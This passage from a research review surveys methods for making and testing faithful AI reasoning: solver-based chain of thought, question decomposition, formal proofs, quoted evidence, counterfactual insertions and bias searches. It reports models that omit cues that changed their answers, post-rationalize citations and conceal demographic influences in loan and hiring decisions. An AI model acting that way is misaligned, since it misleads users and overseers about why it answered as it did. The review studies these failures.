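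| Correctness, with a strong penalty for drifting from the partner | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem, step 120 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 |

The tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score when it worked with the partner, compared with 94.3% for the best correctness-only version. Tandem training barely lowered solo accuracy, while the penalty for drifting lowered it by more than five points.

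There is weaker evidence that the tandem version's reasoning is easier to predict. Its reasoning is less surprising than that of the best correctness-only version, but it also trained for fewer steps. After the same number of steps, correctness-only training produced slightly less surprising reasoning, although that model was also less accurate.

Jiao and colleagues caution that success with a partner doesn't prove that the partner understands the reasoning. The partner might correct errors or work out part of the solution on its own. Neither tandem study tested whether the reasoning was faithful.

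### Explanations written for a known answer

The clearest evidence that followable reasoning need not be faithful comes from a method that starts with the answer. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher model to produce explanations for training other models. The teacher receives a question together with its solution and writes an explanation that connects them. A student model then reads the question and the explanation, and the teacher's reward is

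$$r = r^{SS} - \lambda r^{KL}$$

The first term, $r^{SS}$, is higher when the student assigns a high probability to the correct solution given the explanation. The second, $r^{KL}$, is higher when the explanation contains steps that are likely under the teacher, which is given the solution, but unlikely under the student, which isn't. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

The second term requires each step to make sense to a reader who doesn't know the answer yet. Without it, the teacher could write "$18" repeatedly to make $18 seem likely. Both terms also give extra weight to the worst token, so the teacher can't hide one large leap among many easy steps.

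The explanations worked well as training data. Cetin and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on 17,000 of them, and it averaged 49.5% on three math and science tests. The same student averaged 46.6% when trained instead on edited reasoning from much larger models.

But all of these explanations are post-hoc rationalizations, like Kim and Lee's translations. The researchers then place each explanation before its answer, so that it looks like the reasoning that led there, much as STaR deleted its hints. Such reasoning would probably still earn a high listener reward.

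## Building answers from explicit steps or quoted sources

With all of these training methods, a model can still base its answer on reasons other than the ones it writes down. Some researchers try to prevent this by building the answer from the written steps, so that the steps must help cause it. Others ask for a justification that a reader can check without relying on the model, such as a proof that a proof checker can verify or a claim that can be compared with a source document.

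### Turning a question into a program

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the work between a language model and an ordinary program called a solver. The model translates the question into code, the solver runs the code, and its output is the answer. They did not fine-tune the model, OpenAI's Codex, which learned the format from a few worked examples in its prompt.

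One of the questions in Lyu's thesis, which includes this work, is about Claire, who makes a three-egg omelet every morning. How many dozens of eggs will she eat in four weeks? In shortened form, the model's program was:

```
# How many eggs are in a dozen? (general knowledge)
dozen = 12
# How many eggs are in an omelet? (from the question)
omelet = 3
# How many omelets does she make in a week? (general knowledge)
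per_week = 7
# How many eggs does she eat in four weeks?
eggs = omelet * per_week * 4
# How many dozens is that?
answer = eggs / dozen
```

Python runs this and gets 7. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model correctly worked out that Claire eats 84 eggs, then gave 84 as its answer without converting to dozens.

Let $Q$ be the question, $C$ the chain of thought or code, $A$ the answer and $M$ the model. Both methods start with $C = M(Q)$, but they get the answer differently:

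$$A = M(Q, C) \;\text{ (chain of thought)}, \qquad A = \text{solver}(C) \;\text{ (Faithful Chain-of-Thought)}$$

The solver does not receive the question, so the question can affect the answer only through the code. If someone changes the 3 to a 6, the answer becomes 14.

In this method, the code is verifiably faithful by construction, but the comments are not, because Python skips these lines, which start with "#". *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on the faithfulness of reasoning models, still describes the method as a whole as verifiably faithful by construction. Lyu examined 100 wrong answers to grade-school math problems and found 24 in which the comment contained a correct subquestion but the code failed to answer it. Removing all the comments made little difference to accuracy on the math problems. The comments are meant for people who don't read code, so the guarantee of faithfulness doesn't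 protect those readers.

The code also doesn't explain why the model wrote it. If a leaked answer key for the duck problem wrongly listed $26, the model could write a program that assumes the muffins are made with eggs from elsewhere. The program would accurately record how the system calculated $26, but not that the model made this assumption because of the key.

One of Lyu's experiments suggests that Codex was not usually working backwards from an answer in this way. When Codex had to predict its program's output instead of passing the program to the solver, its accuracy on grade-school math fell by 50.8 percentage points. A model that can't predict its own program's output probably hadn't settled on an answer before writing the program. This inference doesn't apply to today's models, which can solve such problems without help. It also didn't hold for all of Codex's tasks, since accuracy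 on plans for a kitchen robot rose by 2.9 points without the solver.

### Where translation goes wrong

*Logic-LM* (2023) uses the same design for logic puzzles and describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. A correct formulation is needed for a correct answer, but not for a faithful explanation. In one of Lyu's examples, Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 if he eats donuts, and the problem is to find how much his weight will differ between the two diets after five weeks. The correct answer is 15 pounds, but the model's code gave the loss and the gain the same sign. The code still shows exactly how the system reached its wrong answer.

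Handing the calculation to a solver often improves accuracy too. These are results for Codex with one attempt per question:

| Task | Chain of thought | Faithful Chain-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Family relationships in short stories | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| General-knowledge questions with several steps | 72.5% | 63.0% |

One of the general-knowledge questions is whether a pear would sink in water. The model recalls the densities of pears and water, then writes a program that compares them. Comparing two numbers is easy, and the solver can't check whether the densities are right. The method therefore suits questions that contain all the information needed to answer them and can be translated exactly into a program.

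*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists two weaknesses of translating a question into formal language for a solver: a small slip can ruin the result, and the translation can lose information that the solver needs. One remedy is to translate the question several times and take the majority answer, though this would not correct a misreading repeated in most of the translations.

Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, object that the method needs models specialized in code and struggles with ambiguous tasks. Their model writes a logic program and then simulates running it instead of using a solver. They report the best results at the time on seven of nine reasoning benchmarks. But the simulated run may not follow the program, so they have to measure how faithful it is. The overlap between the relations in the program and those in the simulated run was 8.6%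 higher when the reasoning succeeded.

### Hiding the question from the model that reasons

A question about air traffic is hard to translate into code. For such questions, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) keeps the reasoning in English but divides it among several fine-tuned models, each given only part of the problem. The system, Selection-Inference, starts from a list of statements and a question.

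In one example, the question is what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model picks two statements from the list, that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. The inference model receives only these two statements and infers that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. The selection model then pairs this conclusion with the statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and the inference model infers that more runways usually mean less congestion. After each step, another model, the halter, decides whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it is, the halter picks the answer choice that best matches the conclusion, this time without the question as input.

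With $K$ for the statements, $S$ for the selection, $I$ for the conclusion and $O$ for the answer choices, the last step is

$$S = M_{\text{select}}(K, Q), \qquad I = M_{\text{infer}}(S), \qquad A = M_{\text{halt}}(I, O)$$

The selection model outputs only the labels of statements, such as "sent 3", and a program fills in the text, so the model can't invent a fact. The inference model doesn't see the question, so it can't work toward an answer. Creswell and Shanahan trained each model separately on individual steps from worked examples, and never on whether the final answer was right. An outcome-only reward would reinforce bad steps that ended in a correct answer, but this training doesn't.

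Using models with 7 billion parameters, the system correctly answered 88.1% of a set of true-or-false logic problems and 78.1% of a set of grade-school science questions, well above the comparison models. It could answer "Unknown" if it ran out of steps. When the list of statements for the science questions included irrelevant ones, the system was correct on 83.7% of the questions it did not decline to answer.

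This guarantee is weaker than a solver's because, as Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge, the inference model may draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. A reader can check each step, but can't as easily see why the selection model chose the statements it did. That model sees the question, so a user's opinion in the question could lead it to pick only statements that favor one answer. Every step might then be true and valid even though the model left out contrary evidence. The system also considers many possible lines of reasoning and keeps those that another model scores highest, so the reader doesn't see the rejected ones.

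The system needs a supplied list of statements sufficient to answer the question, which most users don't have.

### Breaking a question into smaller ones

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea without a list of facts or any new training. One of the paper's questions is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model might split this into a subquestion for each band about how many members it had. In factored decomposition, a separate call to the model answers each subquestion without access to the original question. A last call receives the original question, the subquestions and their answers, and gives the final answer. If the user has said that the answer is probably yes, the calls that count band members don't include that suggestion.

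They compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model writes the subquestions and answers in one continuous text. They tested all three on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude. Two of the faithfulness measures show how much the answer depends on the written reasoning when it is cut short or mistakes are inserted, as in the tests of REMUL. Greater dependence gives a higher score. Another measure is how much accuracy changes when the prompt pushes the model toward a particular answer.

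| Method | Accuracy | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes | Change under biased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 |

When the model wrote and answered subquestions in one text, its answer depended much more on the reasoning, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the model was also easier to sway than with an ordinary chain of thought, because it could still see the biased prompt while answering each subquestion. Only factored decomposition, which answers each subquestion in a separate call, reduced that influence. The biased-prompt column shows this reduction, but not whether the reasoning mentions the influence.

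Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples and answered directly, with no written reasoning, so factored decomposition kept about a third of the gain from chain of thought. On elementary science questions, factored decomposition scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% for answering directly. It works best when the parts of a question make sense on their own. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to revise their worked examples because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question.

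The model calls that split the question and give the final answer still see the whole prompt, so a biased model can choose slanted subquestions or ignore the subanswers. The model also answers each subquestion from memory without explaining its answer, so a reader who doubts the size of Guster has to look it up.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof states a theorem and every step of its proof in an exact language, so that a program can check whether each step follows. In Lean, a widely used language of this kind, a small component called the kernel makes the final check. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is or who wrote it. If the kernel is sound and the proof adds no assumptions of its own, the theorem is true as stated. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but it flags the gap.

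The words "as stated" matter. Lean accepts all of these, where `rfl` tells it to confirm that the two sides come to the same thing:

```
example : (16 - 3 - 4) * 2 = 18 := rfl
example : (16 - 3) * 2 = 26 := rfl
example : 16 + 2 = 18 := rfl
```

The first line correctly solves the duck problem. The second comes from misreading the part about muffins, and the third adds eggs to dollars. All three are true statements about numbers, and Lean cannot check which one matches Janet's problem. A person has to compare the formal statement with the question. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but in advanced mathematics the statement may rest on many definitions that also need checking.

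Here too, a model may translate the problem. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give Axiom Math's system a problem in ordinary language, and the system writes the Lean statement and proves it. People write the accompanying journal articles.

Proofs in ordinary language are much harder to check. When OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct after hearing from experts, but an attempt it had been confident about was wrong.

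### A verified proof and the route to it

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and grouped the results into 372 families. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, and that about 42% of the main results have a formal version.

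A mathematician who has checked the formal statement of a result in that 42% has very strong grounds for believing the result. But the proof may not describe how the model found it. Some families contain alternative proofs of the same result, and Lean would accept any valid one, regardless of which the model found first. OpenAI released separate summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. People also edited the write-up of a result on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable.

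OpenAI had described its order of work more fully in August, when it published ten results from a version of its Astra model. It said in a statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts and that the model then wrote the Lean proofs. Each Lean proof is therefore a translation of a finished argument, like the output of Kim and Lee's translator, but its checker is far more reliable. OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each result, but this is ordinary text, and Lean can't check whether it is faithful.

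A proof can also be valid without showing where its ideas came from. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI seemed to overlook in its first press release. The earlier work doesn't make the theorem less true, but it changes who deserves credit and how inventive the model appears. An independent panel of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI estimated the computing power for the October release but did not publish the prompts or name the model.

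Formal proof works for claims that people can state exactly. These include much of mathematics and some properties of software, such as whether a program always sorts a list correctly, but not whether a defendant will reoffend. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is new or important, or whether anyone understands the proof. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) separates checking a proof from understanding its ideas, and reports that the panel wants funding for mathematicians to work on understanding them.

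### Training a model to quote its evidence

Most questions people ask have no formal statement, but many are answered in some document. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) presents GopherCite, a system that answers a question and supports the answer with a quotation. The model writes the quotation in a special syntax so that a program can confirm it appears verbatim in the source. People rate whether the quotation supports the answer, because that requires judgment.

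The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these ratings. The system uses it to rank several candidate answers and return the best one, and can decline to answer if even the best candidate scores too low. The reward model also supplies the score for reinforcement learning. The researchers report large improvements from both the ranking and the reinforcement learning.

Quoting a source gives the reader a short passage to check instead of a whole document. Checking that the quotation matches the source word for word rules out invented quotations. But a genuine quotation can mislead out of context, and the document itself can be wrong. The ratings also don't depend on whether the model took its answer from the passage or from memory.

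Accurate citations can be of little use if they support only the trivial parts of an answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites two documents for the word "novel" and three for the title, but none for "three months", the fact the person asked for. A measure that averages over the citations present would miss this, because it counts the trivial citations but not the missing one.

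### Citing a source and using it

Wallat and colleagues distinguish a correct citation, which supports the statement it is attached to, from a faithful one, which the model actually used to produce the statement. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents, one saying that Berlin is the capital and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the second document, the citation is wrong. If it cites the first, the citation is correct, but the model may have reached the answer without the documents and then found one that agreed, which would produce the same output. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for citing a source to fit an answer already reached. It is post-hoc rationalization applied to sources.

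They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. The support requirement is questionable for the same reason as Barez and colleagues' requirement that faithful reasoning be sound. If a model misreads a document and cites it, the citation correctly identifies where the error came from.

How a system produces its citations limits how faithful they can be. Some systems write the whole answer and then search for supporting documents, so their citations can't reflect how they got the answer. Others retrieve documents first and write the answer and citations from them, which allows faithful citations but doesn't ensure them.

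Wallat and colleagues tested a system of the second type, Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give answers grounded in documents. For each question, the model received five passages from Wikipedia and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it without context to the end of a different document. They asked the question again with the altered document included. A model that cites the documents it drew its answer from should not cite one just because it contains that phrase.

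With the phrase added to a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues describe this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The figure is the rate at which the model cited documents the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it doesn't give the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The altered document may also have influenced the new answer, especially if it was already about penguins. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer, and that they tested only one model. Still, the results are good evidence that Command R+ often chose citations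 by matching words.

When the question is what the capital of Germany is, it hardly matters whether the model used document 1, because the reader can confirm the answer in the document. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may not be able to tell whether a passage supports the claim. A doctor who sees a citation to a clinical guideline may assume that the model applied the guideline, when it answered from memory and would have given the same answer if the guideline had said something else.

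That suggests a more direct test, which Wallat and colleagues propose but did not run. If someone changes document 1 to say the capital is Munich, a model that relies on the document should either change its answer or stop citing it and use other evidence. A model that still answers "Berlin" and cites document 1 was not relying on it.

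## Testing explanations by changing the question

Changing Berlin to Munich in a source document is one case of a more general test. A researcher asks a question, changes one detail in it and asks again. The altered question is called a counterfactual input. If the answer changes, the researcher checks whether the new explanation mentions the altered detail.

Cheah and colleagues give the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a coworker's report. Asked why Jordan stayed, a model picks "to be helpful" over "to take credit". The researcher then adds the word "secretly" before "stayed late", and the model picks "to take credit". A faithful explanation would now mention the secrecy. If the model still writes about Jordan's generosity, its explanation leaves out the word that changed its answer.

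The researcher doesn't need to know how the model reached its first answer, because the two questions differ by only one word. If the answer changes, either that word or chance caused the change. A model that picks its tokens at random can give different answers to the same question, so researchers either switch off the randomness or repeat the test many times.

### The four outcomes

The inserted word may or may not change the answer, and the explanation may or may not mention it. Suppose 200 tests of one model come out like this:

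| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Answer stayed the same | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The obvious failures are the 20 cases where a word changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention it. The 10 mentions in the bottom row are also failures, because the explanation cites a word that didn't change the answer.

The simplest score uses only the top row. The model mentioned 80 of the 100 words that changed its answer, so it scores 80%. But a model can raise this score without making its explanations more informative. If it mentioned the inserted word 90% of the time, whether or not the word changed its answer, it would score 90%, but its mentions wouldn't help readers identify the words that did. A model that copied the whole question into every explanation would score 100%.

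Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore use both rows. Their measure, Phi-CCT (short for phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test), is the correlation between influence and mention. If $I$ is 1 when the answer changes and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is 1 when the explanation mentions the word and 0 otherwise, then for the table above

$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \text{corr}(I, M) = \frac{80 \times 90 - 20 \times 10}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 90 \times 110}} \approx 0.70$$

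The score is 1 if the model mentions exactly the words that changed its answer. The model that mentions 90% of all words scores 0, because the top of the fraction becomes 90 × 10 − 10 × 90. Siegel and colleagues prove that, except by chance, a model can score above 0 only if its mentions are statistically related to the words' influence on its answer.

An earlier version of the test, by Siegel and colleagues in 2024, measured how much the word shifted the model's probabilities for each answer. This version detects influences too small to change the answer, but it needs probabilities that companies don't always release. Across models and prompts, Phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in the earlier score, while the top-row score explained 9%.

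### When few changes matter

Most inserted words have little effect. One task in the 2025 paper is to identify which of two sentences violates common sense. Only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer on this task.

Suppose the model in the table still mentioned 80% of influential words and 10% of the others, but only 1.4% of words were influential. In 10,000 tests, it would mention 112 of the 140 influential words and 986 of the remaining 9,860. Its Phi-CCT would fall from 0.70 to 0.26, even though it mentioned each kind of word at the same rate as before. Two Phi-CCT scores are therefore hard to compare if the inserted words changed the answer at different rates.

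This also penalizes long explanations, which mention more words of every kind. Qwen scored higher when prompted for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones. To avoid both problems, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of several lengths. For each length, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential words mentioned, then measure the area under the resulting outline. This score, called F-AUROC, runs from 0.5 to 1. The model in the table would score 0.85 no matter how rare influential words were.

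The tests covered 75 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 insertions for each of three tasks. Within each family of models, the larger ones had higher F-AUROC scores. Even a large model can leave a decisive word out of its explanation. In one example, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and Qwen 2.5 72B has to say whether the man is outdoors. It gave 99.8% probability to "neutral", explaining that he could be sweeping inside. When the building was described as "grayish", it gave 93.8% to "entailment", explaining that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, without mentioning the color.

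These were all commonsense tasks, in which an accurate model's real reasons are probably ones people would approve of. Siegel and colleagues warn that such tests could overestimate faithfulness if models tend to omit reasons people would object to, such as a demographic bias. Matching words is also a crude way to detect a mention. The 2024 paper acknowledges that this method can miss synonyms and that it gives full credit to an illogical explanation containing the right word.

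*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a related correlation to test eight models that answer questions about images. Explanations written after the answer scored higher than reasoning written before it, for every model on both datasets. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 0.317 when it explained afterward and 0.177 when it reasoned first. Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they identify what mattered. But reasoning written before an answer may mention more details that turn out not to matter, which would lower its score even if it included at least as many of the influential ones. The paper describes the experiment as an initial feasibility test.

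### From inserted words to suggested answers

Researchers first looked for individual failures. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained one language model to insert words that would change another's answer. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model being tested labeled this pair "neutral". When the word "blue" was inserted before "suit", the model reasonably switched to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the suit's color.

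Atanasova and colleagues tested several versions of a small T5 model on three datasets and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. Depending on the version, they found an inserted word that changed the answer without appearing in the explanation for up to 37% of the e-SNLI pairs and up to 59% of a set of commonsense questions. They point out that these figures don't estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. They tried up to 32 insertions per question and needed only one to succeed, so a longer search could have found more such cases.

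Turpin and colleagues (2023) used cues instead of inserted words, and tested reasoning written before the answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes two of these cues. One suggests an answer to the model, and the other is a set of worked examples in which the right choice is always (A). In the paper's simplified illustration, a model correctly works out that 3! = 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. When the prompt suggests that the answer is 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and picks 3. The cue changed the reasoning as well as the answer, so a reader would see the mathematical mistake but not what caused it.

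In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) reports that the models disclosed their use of a cue in well under 20% of cases. This figure combines all six kinds of cue, so it could hide large differences between them. Reinforcement learning on outcomes improved disclosure at first, but the gains soon leveled off.

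Cheah and colleagues note that both this study and Atanasova and colleagues' test count only influential cases. A model could therefore earn a high score by mentioning everything, which makes high scores suspect but not low ones, since indiscriminate mentioning can only raise the score.

Parcalabescu and Frank make a different criticism, that nobody can expect a model to mention a cue it doesn't recognize. This is more convincing when the cue is a pattern in the worked examples than when it is a plainly suggested answer. In either case, the explanation still leaves out something a person relying on it would want to know.

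### Reversed comparisons

Few real prompts contain planted cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts without them. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and filtered out ambiguous pairs so that answering "yes" to both or "no" to both would be contradictory.

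One pair compares the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In one response, it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked the reverse, whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these responses, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart. Each argument can seem reasonable alone, but together they show that the model didn't apply a single rule about geography.

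The full test used 4,834 pairs and 15 leading models, with 10 responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned toward "yes" or toward "no" on that type of question by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

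GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.04%, or two pairs, when it reasoned at length before answering, and 1.84% when it didn't. The criteria catch only large, systematic contradictions on one kind of question, so the remaining pairs may also include unfaithful explanations.

Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean toward an answer first and then build an argument for it. But they acknowledge that rewording a question might instead change which facts a model recalls, leading it to a different answer. Two findings favor their interpretation. Models sometimes changed a fact, such as a film's release date, in just the way needed to keep giving the same answer. The lean was also partly detectable in the models' activations before any reasoning appeared.

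### Influences nobody planted

A reversed comparison reveals a contradiction, but it doesn't identify the detail that swayed the model. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for such details. They applied it to hiring, loan approval and university admissions, with seven models from 2025. The search works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests details that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's gender or how formal the writing is.
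2. For each detail, a language model rewrites many applications in two ways, one that emphasizes the detail and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes its reasoning.
4. A statistical test checks whether one version succeeds more often than the other, with a correction for the number of details tested.
5. Another language model reads the reasoning for the pairs that got different decisions. If more than 30% of it cites the detail, the search drops that detail. Otherwise it reports an unmentioned bias.

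In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debts that were too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed.

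The search found unmentioned biases in all seven models. Every gender bias favored women, and every racial or ethnic bias favored the minority group. The effects were small, mostly between 2 and 5 percentage points. The search also found influences that earlier audits of these tasks hadn't covered. For example, two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written formally. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or unfair. A lender could have a legitimate reason to consider some of these details.

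They checked the search by instructing a model to favor or disfavor certain details, either openly or without saying so in its reasoning. The search reported 85% of the secret biases and correctly dropped all of the open ones. Real biases are harder to test for, because rewriting an application can change more than the intended detail. A separate check for unintended changes removed 42% of the suggested details before testing.

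The results are better evidence of a model's overall pattern than of how it treated any one applicant. A difference of 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications is a net difference of about 92 approvals. Other pairs may have received different decisions because of chance or incidental wording, and in those cases an explanation that didn't mention religion wouldn't have omitted the cause.

The mention check can also overstate how much a model discloses. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's likely background and, in loan decisions, called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The paper's definition counts dismissing a detail as mentioning it. But if the detail did affect the decision, the explanation would be false, and arguably more misleading than leaving the detail out. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the check counts Grok's remarks as disclosure too readily.

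### Predicting the model's other answers

Checking whether an explanation mentions a particular detail works only if the researcher has thought of the right one. Simulatability tests instead measure how well a reader of an explanation can predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two kinds in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's answers to new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's answer and an explanation, and then predict its answer to an altered version of the input.

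Some of a model's answers are easy to predict without an explanation, so Hase and Bansal had participants make each prediction before seeing explanations and again afterwards. They also chose inputs so that the model was wrong half the time. Otherwise participants could have done well by working out the right answer and assuming the model would give it.

The 32 undergraduates in the study made 2,166 predictions of model outputs for movie reviews and income records. The explanations came from five techniques, such as listing the words with the most weight in a decision, and weren't text written by the model. In one test, the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model rated both as positive. Three of six people predicted this before seeing explanations, and five of six did afterward. One explanation showed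 that "funny" and "moment" counted most toward the positive rating.

Most techniques had no clear effect. One raised accuracy on income records by 11 percentage points, and another raised accuracy on altered inputs by almost 10. But these were the only two statistically significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had made its decision. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. On movie reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Explanations that combined several techniques were among the highest rated but didn't clearly help people predict the model's output.

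*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models wrote. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't.

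Precision is the share of a reader's predictions that match the model's actual answers. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it wrote them before the answer and 83.9% when it wrote them afterwards. Guessing would be right about half the time. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so noisy ratings can't fully explain the near-zero correlation.

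The BLT explanation can satisfy a reader because its facts are correct and its argument is sensible, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 will apply the same principle to the next question. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models on human approval may not make their explanations better guides to the models' behavior.

But a prediction can fail even when the explanation is faithful. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks and then denies that pigs can, it may be applying its stated rule consistently but misclassifying pigs as non-omnivores. Precision also excludes questions for which the explanation implies no answer, so a model could score well with explanations that imply very little. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, the variety of questions for which an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answer.

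Their study didn't measure how well people predicted the answers before reading the explanations. Someone who knows about food in Morocco might guess many of them without help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds this comparison for both human readers and language models. Language models are cheaper than human readers, and GPT-4 agreed with Chen and colleagues' human readers about as well as those readers agreed with each other. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can ignore the explanation and predict the answer from its own knowledge, in which case it will score the same whether the explanation is good or useless.

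### Consistent outputs and the process behind them

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests only compare outputs, and a model could produce its answer and its explanation through separate internal processes that happen to agree. They regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

They also compared existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. If all the tests measured one property, they should mostly agree. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. It follows the model's use of its input more closely than the existing tests do, but like them, they classify it as a measure of self-consistency.

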